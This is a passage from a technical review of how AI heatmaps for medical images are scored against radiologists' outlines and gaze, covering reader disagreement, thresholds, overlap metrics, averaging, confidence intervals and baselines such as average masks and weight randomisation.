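Having one reader annotate each image takes the least work. In *A novel abnormality annotation database for COVID-19 affected frontal lung X-rays*, six radiologists divided up the 1,749 X-rays. The researchers wrote that several readers per film would have been ideal, but that the pandemic left too little time. With only one reader per image, there is no way to tell how much of a low score comes from the annotation rather than the AI explanation.

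If several readers outline the same lesion, researchers can use the area that any reader marked (the union), that more than half marked (the majority) or that all marked (the intersection). They can also score the heatmap against each reader separately and average the results. Suppose three radiologists each mark a strip of air 1 centimetre wide, but each places it half a centimetre further inward than the last. One heatmap highlights a 2-centimetre band covering all three strips, and another highlights only the middle strip.

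| Reference | Width of reference | IoU of the wide heatmap | IoU of the narrow heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Union | 2 cm | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Majority | 1 cm | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Intersection | 0 cm | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Each reader separately, then averaged | 1 cm each | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The wide heatmap scores higher when the reference is the union of the radiologists' outlines, and the narrow one scores higher when the reference is the area most of them marked, even though the image and the outlines are the same in both cases.

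Readers can also vote on whether a finding is present. In *Prediction of oxygen requirement in patients with COVID-19*, three radiologists labelled each test film and the majority decided. A consensus procedure adds discussion. For the VinDr-CXR test set, three radiologists annotated each film independently, then two radiologists with more experience reviewed their work and agreed on the final annotations. For the training set, Nguyen and colleagues published all three readings separately.

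Their counts suggest how much the procedure can matter. In the training set, labeled by majority vote, 1.2% of films showed a calcification and 1.0% showed interstitial lung disease, a scarring or inflammation of the tissue around the air sacs. In the test set, labeled by consensus, the figures were 6.5% and 7.4%. Both sets came from the same two hospitals, and a similar share of films had no finding (71% in training and 68% in test). The test patients were younger, with a median recorded age of 32 compared with 44 in the training set, but that would hardly explain more calcifications. A more likely reason is that a majority vote discards a subtle finding noticed by only one of three readers, while a senior reviewer can restore it.

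Readers' outlines can also be combined statistically. *The Worrisome Impact of an Inter-rater Bias on Neural Network Training* (2019) mentions an algorithm that estimates the combined outline and each reader's performance together. It starts from a provisional outline, estimates how well each reader matches it, gives the better readers more weight, and repeats. But if most readers share a bias, they will match the provisional outline best and gain weight. Nichyporuk and colleagues object more generally to treating disagreement as noise around one true outline, since several outlines of the same disease may be equally valid. If so, scoring against each reader separately is better because it keeps the disagreement visible.

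### How far experts differ

In *Hide-and-Seek Attribution*, Atad, Marka and colleagues (2026) asked two radiologists to outline spinal metastases (cancer that has spread to the spine) on CT images of 94 vertebrae. The two main types are blastic metastases, which form extra bone and look bright on CT, and lytic metastases, which destroy bone and look dark. Some vertebrae contain both.

The researchers used radiologist A's lesions as the reference and scored radiologist B against them. Precision, $P$, is the share of B's lesions that A had also marked. Recall, $R$, is the share of A's lesions that B had also marked. Any overlap between the two outlines counted as a match. The detection F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are:

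$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| | Blastic | Lytic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lesions A marked | 142 | 61 |
| Lesions B marked | 156 | 83 |
| A's lesions that B also marked | 138 | 46 |
| A's lesions that B missed | 4 | 15 |
| Lesions that only B marked | 18 | 37 |
| Average detection F1 | 0.84 | 0.51 |

Pooling all the lesions in the table would give higher F1 values, 0.93 and 0.64. When F1 is averaged over vertebrae, a vertebra with a single disputed lesion counts as much as one with several agreed lesions. With either method, the radiologists agreed much less about lytic lesions, which can resemble harmless age-related changes in the bone. A heatmap that highlighted the 37 lytic lesions that only B marked would be counted as wrong in this study, but as right if B had supplied the reference.

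When both radiologists marked the same lesion, they drew similar borders for both types. They disagreed mainly about which dark patches were cancer, and drawing more carefully would not have resolved that.

The liver scans showed a more extreme version of the same pattern. Two radiologists annotated 16 scans with contrast and 16 without, and *TriALS* reports their agreement as a Dice score, which is twice the size of the shared region divided by the sum of the two regions' sizes. The average was 0.742 with contrast and 0.574 without. On nearly every scan, the readers either agreed almost perfectly on the outline or disagreed completely about whether a lesion was visible. The standard deviation without contrast was 0.490, close to the maximum for scores between 0 and 1 with that mean. Reporting only the mean would wrongly suggest that the radiologists usually drew moderately similar outlines.

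In the REFLACX data, the average IoU in the second round was 0.75 for an enlarged heart, 0.37 for consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) and 0.27 for abnormalities of the pleura, the lining around the lung. The same radiologists reached 0.92 when they drew boxes around the whole chest, so clumsy drawing can't explain the low values. Some are low because the marked region is thin. If two readers mark a strip 1 centimetre wide and their marks are half a centimetre apart, their IoU is 0.33. The same shift in a region 10 centimetres wide gives an IoU of 0.90. An IoU of 0.4 could therefore be a poor result for a heart but a good one for a thin rim of air.

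### Findings that resist an outline

In some diseases, such as multiple sclerosis, lesions have no clear edge to trace. They fade gradually into the surrounding brain, and around them there may be diffusely abnormal white matter, an intermediate kind of damage. According to Nichyporuk and colleagues, this has no universally accepted definition, so some readers include more of it in their outlines than others do. More careful tracing can't produce a correct border if experts haven't agreed on what it should include.

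Fluid spread through both lungs poses a similar problem on chest X-rays. An annotator can box the lungs, but if the boxes cover half the film, a point chosen at random will land inside them half the time. Smaller boxes around the densest areas would penalise a heatmap for highlighting fluid elsewhere. It may be better to record only that the disease is present and leave it out of the overlap score, as Nguyen and colleagues did for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which they labelled without a box.

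An abnormality can also consist of something missing or out of place. A lytic lesion is missing bone, but it leaves a dark area to outline. When part of a lung collapses, the signs can include a smaller lung, a raised diaphragm and a heart pulled to one side, so an annotator could mark either the collapsed part or the structures that have moved. VinDr-CXR includes boxes for mediastinal shift, a sideways displacement of the heart and the other structures between the lungs. A radiologist recognises the shift by comparing the position of these structures with the rest of the chest, so a heatmap could lose points for highlighting relevant evidence outside the box.

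### Eye tracking as a reference

With eye tracking, doctors do not have to draw anything. A camera follows the doctor's eyes as the doctor reads an image, and software converts the location and length of each pause into a gaze map that researchers can compare with the AI's heatmap.

In *Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions*, Duong, Johny and colleagues (2024) showed 22 genetics clinicians and 22 non-clinicians 16 photographs of children and teenagers, ten of which showed someone with a genetic condition. Participants viewed each face for seven seconds and said whether the person had a condition and, if so, which one. People tend to look at the eyes, nose and mouth, so the researchers subtracted the average gaze pattern. They then trimmed the model's occlusion maps to cover about as much of the face as the gaze maps, roughly 7%.

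For clinicians who correctly recognised that a person was affected, the IoU between gaze and heatmap averaged 0.15. Two random selections of 7% of the pixels would give about 0.04, so the overlap was small but probably more than chance. The gaze of clinicians and non-clinicians who answered correctly overlapped much more, with an IoU of 0.47. Yet 18 clinicians named Down syndrome from the photograph and only one non-clinician did, so people can look at similar places without drawing the same conclusions.

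In radiology, *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) compared Grad-CAM maps with the gaze of five radiologists on 91 chest X-rays. One radiologist's gaze had a correlation of 0.632 with the average of the other four. A plain silhouette of the lung region matched gaze just as well, at 0.637, because radiologists spend most of their time looking there. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) reports correlations of 0.55 and 0.58 between radiologists' horizontal and vertical eye movements and presents them as a sign of consistent inspection. However, a shared habit of looking at the lungs and heart could produce much of that agreement.

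Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues corrected for the habit by subtracting the correlation between each map and the average gaze over all films:

$$\mathrm{sNCC}=\mathrm{NCC}(G,S)-\mathrm{NCC}(C,S)$$

Here NCC is the correlation between two maps, $S$ is the map under test, $G$ is the radiologists' gaze on that film and $C$ is the average gaze. The lung silhouette's score fell to −0.187. The best Grad-CAM maps scored 0.029 and the radiologists 0.028, and the researchers concluded that heatmaps can resemble a radiologist's gaze as much as another radiologist's gaze does. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the scale runs from −2 to 2 and both scores are close to 0, which is what a random map would score. On a second measure, the radiologists still scored higher than the heatmaps after correction. The best heatmap was an equal mixture of the maps for all 14 labels, including findings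 absent from the film, so it didn't explain any particular prediction.

A gaze map doesn't show which finding a radiologist was considering, but their dictation can help. In the REFLACX recordings, radiologists were most likely to be looking inside the ellipse marking an abnormality about 2.5 seconds before they finished mentioning it. Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2023), in *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation*, used this link to extract the gaze for each dictated finding, then used that gaze to train a classifier to locate abnormalities.

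Gaze data show where a doctor looked and for how long, but not why. A radiologist who lingers at the top of a lung may have seen a pneumothorax or may be ruling one out. Duong and colleagues warn that an expert may spot the decisive sign at once and spend the remaining time on less obvious ones, so the longest pause can fall on weaker evidence. They also tried a reference closer to the reasons for a diagnosis. A specialist outlined the facial features that a medical catalogue lists for each condition, wherever they were visible in the photograph. Participants' gaze on these features showed no specific pattern that separated clinicians from non-clinicians.

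## Computing an overlap score

An outline only separates the pixels inside it from those outside, whereas a heatmap can have a different value at every pixel. Most overlap scores compare two regions, so researchers first have to turn the heatmap into a region. How they do this can change the result as much as which score they use.

### From heatmap to region

The heatmap and the annotation need the same number of pixels. Chapagai and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 whose last grid has only 10 by 10 cells for films of 320 by 320 pixels. They enlarged their heatmaps by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between cell centres with weighted averages of the nearest cells. The enlarged map looks smooth but is still based on 100 values, each covering 1,024 pixels. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) instead shrinks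 the radiologists' boxes to fit the heatmap's grid. This avoids false detail, but a nodule smaller than a cell is then either enlarged to a full cell or lost.

Some methods give negative values to pixels that lower the score for the disease. Chapagai and colleagues discarded these values from their LIME and SHAP maps, as Grad-CAM does by definition. Bertolini and colleagues tried averaging absolute values across the network's grids, so that evidence against dead tissue counted as much as evidence for it, and their scores hardly changed. Dropping the negative values makes more sense when comparing a map with outlined disease, because a patch of healthy lung may lower the score for pneumothorax without being part of the pneumothorax.

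Researchers may also smooth the map. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) built a chest X-ray classifier that divides the film into 64 square patches, scores each patch separately and averages the scores. Its heatmap is the grid of patch scores, so it looks blocky. To smooth it, they shift the film many times, produce a map for each shift and average the maps. With patches 64 pixels wide and shifts of one pixel, this takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 maps per film. Smoothing can move the brightest point outside the annotated region, which changes a hit to a miss.

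The last step is to choose a threshold, the value above which a pixel counts as highlighted. The simplest choice is a fixed value. *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* (2023) describes rescaling each Grad-CAM map to a common range, keeping the pixels above 0.5, and drawing a box around each connected patch. If the rescaling always sets the brightest pixel to 1, even a map with no strong evidence will produce a region.

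Another rule keeps a set percentage of the pixels. Faruqui and Dubey kept the top half, while Bertolini and colleagues tried several percentages down to 5%. The region is the same size whether the disease is large or small, which limits the IoU. If a lesion covers 4% of the film and the rule keeps 50%, the IoU can't exceed 0.04/0.50 = 0.08, even if the heatmap ranks every lesion pixel first. Bertolini and colleagues rejected IoU for this reason and instead reported the share of the kept region inside the outline, but that share has the same ceiling of 0.08 in this example. Also, after a method discards negative values, more than half the pixels may be exactly zero, leaving no principled way to pick the top half.

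Otsu's method chooses the threshold from the map itself. It tries every possible threshold $t$ and keeps the one that best separates the dark pixels from the bright ones, meaning the one that maximises

$$\sigma_B^2(t)=w_0(t)\,w_1(t)\,\big[\mu_1(t)-\mu_0(t)\big]^2$$

Here $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of pixels below and above the threshold, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are their average values. Chapagai and colleagues used this method for their IoU scores. The method needs no annotations and adapts to each map, but it will split almost any map in two, including one with no distinct bright area.

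Researchers who have spare annotated images can tune the threshold instead. For each finding, Wienholt and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest mean IoU on 234 validation films, then applied it to 668 test films. Tuning on the test films would inflate the score, because the threshold would fit the quirks of those films. Researchers also have few films to tune on when a finding is rare.

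### The formulas

Let $H$ be the highlighted region, $G$ the reference annotation, and $|\cdot|$ the number of pixels in a region. Four scores compare the two regions:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|H\cap G|}{|H\cup G|},\qquad \mathrm{Dice}=\frac{2\,|H\cap G|}{|H|+|G|}$$

$$\mathrm{Precision}=\frac{|H\cap G|}{|H|},\qquad \mathrm{Recall}=\frac{|H\cap G|}{|G|}$$

Precision is the share of the highlighted area that is diseased according to the annotation. Recall is the share of the annotated disease that the map highlights. (These count pixels, whereas the precision and recall of the two radiologists who outlined spinal metastases counted whole lesions.)

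IoU and Dice carry the same information about any one image, since $\mathrm{Dice}=2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$. Dice is higher than IoU unless both are 0 or 1. An IoU of 0.25 and a Dice score of 0.40 describe the same overlap, so a reader who compares one study's IoU with another's Dice could mistake them for different amounts of overlap.

Other scores use the heatmap's values directly and need no threshold. If $h_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ after negative values are set to zero, then

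$$\mathrm{Share\ inside}=\frac{\sum_{i\in G}h_i}{\sum_i h_i}$$

The hit rate uses only the brightest pixel. For $N$ cases, with $p_n$ the brightest pixel in case $n$ and $G_n$ the annotation, it is

$$\mathrm{Hit\ rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\,[\,p_n\in G_n\,]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The area under the precision-recall curve covers all thresholds at once. The researcher lowers the threshold step by step from the brightest value to the darkest, computes precision $P_k$ and recall $R_k$ at each step, and adds up

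$$\mathrm{AUPRC}=\sum_k (R_k-R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

starting from $R_0=0$. A map scores 1 if every lesion pixel is brighter than every other pixel.

Annotation coverage is the most lenient of these scores. Faruqui and Dubey count a box as covered if the highlighted region fills at least 1% of it, and report the share of the $K$ boxes that pass:

$$\mathrm{Coverage}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{|H\cap B_k|}{|B_k|}\ge 0.01\right]$$

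Since a box can be mostly normal tissue, they consider it enough for a small part of it to be highlighted. Bertolini and colleagues used an even looser test, whether the highlighted region touched the annotation at all. It did in more than 90% of cases even when they kept only the top 5% of pixels, which they took as strong evidence that their maps did not succeed just by highlighting many pixels. But their images were 512 by 512 pixels, so the top 5% is about 13,100 pixels. If these were scattered at random, some would almost certainly land in any sizeable outline.

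### Two maps with almost the same IoU

Suppose a lesion covers 400 pixels of an image. Map A highlights 1,600 pixels, 360 of them in the lesion. Map B highlights 100 pixels, all in the lesion. The union for map A is 1,600 + 400 − 360 = 1,640 pixels, which gives an intersection over union (IoU) of 360/1,640 ≈ 0.22. For map B, the union is just the lesion, so the IoU is 100/400 = 0.25.

Some of the scores also need brightness values. In map A, 400 pixels have a value of 1, and 200 of them are in the lesion. Another 1,200 pixels have a value of 0.5, and 160 of them are in the lesion. All of map B's highlighted pixels have a value of 1, and every other pixel in both maps is 0. The last column of the table gives the expected scores for a map that highlights 1,600 pixels at random.

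| Score | Map A | Map B | Random pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IoU | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Dice | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Precision | 0.225 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Share inside | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| AUPRC | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Brightest pixel in the lesion? | Undecided | Yes | 4% chance |
| Lesion covered (at least 1%)? | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |

Maps A and B have nearly the same IoU, but they would give a clinician different impressions of the lesion. Map A covers almost the whole lesion and 1,240 pixels of healthy tissue. Map B covers no healthy tissue but misses three quarters of the lesion. If the lesion were a pneumothorax, a doctor relying on map A could overestimate its size fourfold, while one relying on map B could badly underestimate it.

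The scores rank the maps differently. Map B has a higher IoU, but map A has a larger area under the precision-recall curve, at 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.225 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.34. Map B has perfect precision for the first quarter of the lesion, but it gives the other 300 lesion pixels the same value as healthy tissue, so they add almost nothing to the area.

Map A could count as a hit or a miss because 400 pixels tie for brightest and only half of them are in the lesion. Real maps can also have ties. In the unsmoothed patch maps of Wienholt and colleagues, every pixel in the brightest patch has the same value, so the result may depend on which one the software picks.

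An uninformative map has an expected precision of 0.04 here because the lesion covers 4% of the image. Map A's precision of 0.225 is therefore more than five times what chance would give. For an enlarged heart that filled a quarter of the film, the same precision would be worse than chance. Chapagai and colleagues corrected for area by dividing the share inside a region by the region's share of the image:

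$$E=\frac{\mathrm{Share\ inside}}{|R|/|\Omega|}$$

$R$ is the region and $\Omega$ is the whole image. A value of 1 means the map is no more concentrated in the region than a uniform map. They used the chest as the region because hospitals frame it differently, which would change the uncorrected share. For the lesion in the example, the formula gives 7 for map A and 25 for map B. The highest possible value is 25 for this lesion but only 4 for the enlarged heart, so the corrected values still aren't fully comparable between large and small findings.

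### Drowning in post-mortem CT

The same effect appears in real data. Drowning is difficult to diagnose after death because no single sign proves it. In *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained three networks to recognise drowning on chest CT scans. AlexNet reached an AUROC of 0.94, VGG16 reached 0.97 and Inception-ResNet-V2 reached 0.98.

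Four radiological technologists each annotated the same 150 images from 25 people who had drowned. They marked fluid in the airways, fluid around the lungs and abnormal shadows in the lungs, using the autopsy and radiology reports as a guide. A more experienced technologist commented on their first drafts, and each annotator revised their own work. Zeng and colleagues kept the four sets of annotations separate. They produced the heatmaps with Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that doesn't use gradients, and scored each map both whole and after removing the weaker areas with Otsu's method.

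The table gives the median scores over the four annotators. Zeng and colleagues call precision "saliency cover" and recall "ground truth cover".

| Network | Map | IoU | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | Whole | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| AlexNet | After Otsu | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| VGG16 | Whole | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| VGG16 | After Otsu | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | Whole | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
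| Inception-ResNet-V2 | After Otsu | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.63 |

Thresholding lowered VGG16's IoU only slightly, from 0.34 to 0.29, but greatly changed what the map covered. The whole map covered nearly all of the annotated area and a great deal of irrelevant tissue, while the thresholded map covered about a third of the annotated area fairly precisely. AlexNet ranked clearly first when the researchers scored whole maps, but VGG16 ranked first after thresholding with Otsu's method.

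Dividing recall by precision gives the size of the highlighted region relative to the annotation, because the overlap cancels out. For the whole maps, the ratio is about 1 for AlexNet, 2.4 for VGG16 and 7 for Inception-ResNet-V2, though these figures are rough because the scores are medians. The ratio limits the IoU, so a region seven times as large as the annotation can't score above 1/7, or 0.14, which is Inception-ResNet-V2's score. Its low IoU therefore reflects the size of its maps, which contained practically everything the annotators had marked. Zeng and colleagues make a similar point but estimate a single ceiling of about 0.35 for all the whole maps, which is too low for AlexNet, whose median was 0.48.

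Their abstract says that about 30%, 40% and 80% of the highlighted areas were irrelevant. The table gives 34%, 63% and 86% for whole maps, and 20%, 38% and 81% after thresholding. The abstract seems to combine AlexNet's figure before thresholding with the other two networks' figures after it, which makes VGG16 look much closer to AlexNet than it was with or without thresholding.

The choice of annotator also affected precision. One technologist drew significantly smaller areas than the other three, so more of each map fell outside them. Against that technologist's annotations, AlexNet's whole maps had a median precision of 0.55, compared with 0.67 to 0.72 against the others', while recall stayed at about 0.67.

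Zeng and colleagues suggest that the more accurate networks matched the annotations less well because they had overfitted, learning quirks of a small training set. The scores don't establish this, because a network that produces coarser maps would show the same low precision and full recall even if it had not overfitted.

### Which cases to score

Heatmap software can produce a map for any finding on any film, including findings that the model predicts are absent or that the patient doesn't have. Many studies score only true positives, where the model reports a finding that is really there, so that a heatmap method isn't penalized for the classifier's mistakes. However, the test cases then depend on what each model detects. A model that detects only large, obvious pneumothoraces will be scored only on those, and may appear to have better heatmaps than a model that also detects the faint ones.

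Wienholt and colleagues compared their patch maps with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, on a standard classifier. They calculated the mean IoU for true positives only, then again with false positives and missed findings included, each scored as 0. They classified cases by whether any highlighted region remained after thresholding, and left out healthy films with no highlight.

| Heatmap | True positives only | Missed and false findings included |
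| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Patch map | 0.164 | 0.056 |
| Patch map multiplied by the film's predicted probability | 0.168 | 0.069 |

Grad-CAM++ matched the outlines best when the disease was present and highlighted, but not when the other cases were included. Those added cases all score 0, so the more of them there were, the more the average dropped. Dividing the second column by the first suggests that true positives made up very roughly 23% of the cases counted for Grad-CAM++ and 41% of those for the multiplied patch map.

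Multiplying by probability accounts for most of the patch map's lead. It keeps the same pixels brightest within a film but makes the whole map fainter when the model gives the finding a low probability, so fewer healthy films have anything above the threshold. This is useful to a doctor, who doesn't want highlights on healthy lungs. But avoiding those highlights is a different ability from outlining disease, and a single average doesn't show which of the two a method is good at.

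Wienholt and colleagues consider the broader average more clinically relevant, because doctors most need reliable visual feedback when the model is wrong. But when the model reports a pneumothorax that isn't there, there is no disease for a map to overlap, so the map scores 0 whether it correctly highlights the chest drain that caused the error or a random rib. It is clearer to report the IoU for true positives alongside the number of missed and false findings.

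Scoring only the findings that the model reported can raise or lower the score. In one dataset, Chapagai and colleagues found that this restriction raised DenseNet-121's hit rate from 0.541 to 0.687 but lowered a vision transformer's from 0.368 to 0.151.

### Averages and missing predictions

Once every case has a score, the usual summary is the mean. The alternative is to pool the pixels, adding up all the overlaps and dividing by the sum of all the unions:

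$$\mathrm{Pooled\ IoU}=\frac{\sum_i|H_i\cap G_i|}{\sum_i|H_i\cup G_i|}$$

Suppose a large finding has an overlap of 3,000 pixels and a union of 5,000, and a small one has an overlap of 50 and a union of 1,000. Their IoUs are 0.60 and 0.05, with a mean of 0.325, but the pooled IoU is 3,050/6,000 = 0.51. A reader who saw only the pooled value would have little idea that the map of the small finding was almost worthless.

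Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EliSeg*, used pooling to score a model that reads a radiology report and outlines the findings it mentions. They wanted to prevent small findings from dominating the result, and pooled scores for subsets also combine exactly into the total. Their test set held similar numbers of each finding, but the pooled IoU was 59.4%, while the mean of the seven findings' scores works out at 54.5%. The pooled figure is higher because enlarged heart scored 84.5% and takes up more pixels than most other findings. Small findings are often the ones a doctor is most likely to miss, which is a reason to report the mean, or at least a separate score for each finding.

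A model may also return no region for a finding that is present. Peng and colleagues counted these cases as empty regions, because otherwise a system could improve its score by not predicting. Pooling weakens this safeguard. Suppose the small finding in the example covers 100 pixels and the model returns nothing for it. The overlap would fall from 50 to 0, and the union from 1,000 to 100. The pooled IoU would rise from 0.51 to 3,000/5,100 = 0.59, whereas the mean would drop from 0.325 to 0.30.

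Each score needs its own rule for blank maps. Chapagai and colleagues counted a blank map as a miss for the hit rate, but gave it the neutral value of 1 for concentration on the chest. For scores based on distance, researchers have to choose a number to assign to blank maps. Peng and colleagues also measured how far apart the borders of the two regions were, ignoring the most extreme 5% of distances, and assigned an empty region a distance equal to the image's diagonal, 1,448 pixels. One system averaged over 1,300 pixels, mainly because it had produced a region for fewer than one finding in seven, so the average does not show that its outlines were badly misplaced.

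### Confidence intervals

A score from a few hundred films would differ slightly with other patients. Researchers usually estimate this uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw 500 patients at random from a test set of 500, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all. They compute the score for this sample and repeat the procedure, often 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores give the 95% confidence interval. Chapagai and colleagues obtained an interval of 0.529 to 0.619 for the DenseNet-121 hit rate of 0.575 on 520 findings.

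Resampling should draw patients rather than individual findings or images. A patient with an enlarged heart often has fluid in the lungs too, and a blurred film may make the maps for both findings less accurate. Treating the two findings as independent makes the interval too narrow. The 600 annotated images in the drowning study came from four people marking the same 25 bodies, so they contain far less independent information than 600 images of different bodies would.

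Peng and colleagues reported no significance tests because their 1,008 findings were not independent and they had trained each system only once. Resampling patients accounts for the dependence between findings, since it keeps each patient's findings together, but it doesn't account for variation between training runs. A network retrained from a different random start may produce different heatmaps, and measuring how much they differ requires repeated training.

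*CLARiTy* (2025) gives results for two versions of a chest X-ray model, one for images 224 pixels wide and the other for images 512 pixels wide. The share of findings with an IoU of at least 0.1 was 0.780 for the first (interval 0.745 to 0.814) and 0.822 for the second (0.789 to 0.854). The intervals overlap, but as *CLARiTy* notes, that is not a test of the difference. Both versions were tested on the same films, and a film that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. It is better to compute the difference between the two methods within each resample and check whether the interval for that difference includes zero, as Chapagai and colleagues did to compare ways of detecting errors. This requires results for every image, and published papers often give only the totals.

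For rare findings, the intervals can be so wide that the ranking means little. Wienholt and colleagues' patch map had a hit rate of 0.794 for pneumothorax, but the interval ran from 0.50 to 1.00.

### Matching the score to the clinical question

Studies also use different thresholds for a good score. Zeng and colleagues used an IoU of 0.5 as the threshold for consistency with the annotators, a convention from object detection in photographs. *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* counts a box as a correct detection if its IoU is at least 0.1. Maps A and B would both meet the second threshold but not the first. Neither result shows what a doctor could do with the maps, so it makes more sense to choose a threshold based on the doctor's task.

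| What the doctor or developer wants to know | Suitable score | What to report with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the map direct the eye to the disease? | Hit rate | Whether the film has other lesions, since one hit is enough to score |
| Could the doctor overlook part of the disease? | Recall, and coverage if there are several lesions | Precision, since highlighting the whole film gives a recall of 1 |
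| Will the doctor spend time on healthy tissue? | Precision or share inside | The lesion's share of the image, which is the value expected by chance |
| How large is the lesion, and where are its edges? | IoU or Dice | The highlighted area divided by the annotated area |
| Which heatmap method ranks the pixels best? | Area under the precision-recall curve | The lesion's share of the image |
| Does the map stay blank on healthy films? | Share of healthy films with any highlight | Recall on diseased films, since a method that never highlights anything would look perfect |

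For coverage, a stricter minimum than 1% would be advisable, given that randomly scattered pixels pass so easily.

Researchers should also process the heatmap to match what the doctor will see. Many viewers display it as a continuous colour overlay, which shows faint areas as well as bright ones. Precision after Otsu's method would then describe an image the doctor never sees, and the share of heatmap intensity inside the annotation would be a closer match. If the viewer instead draws a contour at a fixed value, researchers should compute precision and recall at that value, even if another threshold would give a better IoU.

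## Comparing the score with baselines and human readers

Even a well-chosen score is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* tested one that used the same blurred picture as the heatmap for every patient with pneumonia. The picture was the average of all the bounding boxes in the training and validation data, so it contained nothing about the individual patient. It still separated pixels inside a box from pixels outside it with an AUROC of 0.886. Without this baseline, a new heatmap method with the same AUROC might look successful.

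Four comparisons help to interpret an overlap score.

| Comparison | What it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Average mask: one fixed map shown for every patient | Whether the heatmap locates the disease better than knowing where it usually occurs |
| Untrained model: the same network with random weights | Whether the overlap comes from anything the network learned |
| Localisation model trained on boxes or outlines | How well a model can locate the disease on the same films |
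| Human benchmark: independent experts scored against the same reference | How closely experts agree about the target |

### The average mask

The 2020 study applied the first three comparisons to two public sets of chest X-rays. One has outlines of pneumothorax, with 246 positive films in the test set. The other has boxes around possible pneumonia, with 601 positive test films. The classifiers detected both conditions well. Inception-v3, the network used for the main results, had an AUROC of 0.889 for pneumothorax and 0.936 for pneumonia.

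The researchers produced maps with eight methods. Five were gradient-based: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, and Guided Backpropagation. The others were Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM (which combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation) and XRAI. XRAI divides the image into regions and builds its map from those with the highest Integrated Gradients attribution. The four criteria were overlap with the annotations, sensitivity to weight randomisation, repeatability between two trained copies of one network, and reproducibility between two kinds of network.

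They measured overlap by the area under the precision-recall curve:

| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest-scoring heatmap (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Highest-scoring heatmap (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Localisation model | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method that beat the average mask on either dataset. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the mask, and the other four methods were significantly worse. For pneumonia, the mask beat all seven other methods. XRAI's lead over the mask was modest, at about a third of the gap between the mask and the localisation model for pneumothorax and about two fifths for pneumonia. Its scores also varied greatly between films, with a mean of 0.224 and a standard deviation of 0.240 for pneumothorax.

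The pneumonia annotations are boxes, which cover more of the film than a thin outline does and have a simpler shape, so even the fixed mask overlaps them well. The higher scores for pneumonia therefore don't mean that those maps were better.

A heatmap that scores below the average mask may still be informative. The mask was made from thousands of expert annotations, none of which the classifier saw. It also can't indicate which lung is affected. A coarse heatmap that always highlighted the correct lung but spread across most of it might score no higher than the mask, but a doctor could still learn from it which lung is affected. The comparison does show that the score alone isn't evidence that the model found this patient's disease.

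### Untrained and retrained networks

Heatmaps from a network with random weights may still overlap the disease. For pneumothorax, training improved the overlap for six of the eight methods and made no significant difference for SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients. For pneumonia, it improved the overlap only for plain gradients, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI. SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients overlapped pneumonia better with random weights than with trained ones, probably because their maps follow the brightness and edges of the film, some of which coincide with the disease.

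XRAI had the best overlap on both datasets but failed the weight randomisation test on both. A method passed if its maps from the original and randomised networks were less alike than the maps of two randomly chosen patients. For pneumothorax, the structural similarity (SSIM) between XRAI's original and randomised maps was 0.814, well above the limit of 0.631. One likely reason is that XRAI takes its regions from the image, so the same patchwork appears whatever the weights are. The weights still matter to some extent, since XRAI's overlap with the disease was significantly better after training. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) measured overlap by Dice instead in a shorter paper on the pneumonia films, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, and found no significant fall for XRAI when they randomised the weights. Either way, a high overlap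 score is weak evidence that XRAI shows what the classifier used.

Some of the other verdicts were too close to be a good basis for choosing a method. On the pneumothorax films, Grad-CAM passed with an SSIM of 0.430 against a limit of 0.435, while plain gradients failed with 0.250 against 0.239. Guided Backpropagation had failed on photographs in the work of Adebayo and colleagues. It passed here with 0.355 against 0.359, but only after the researchers had randomised the last layer.

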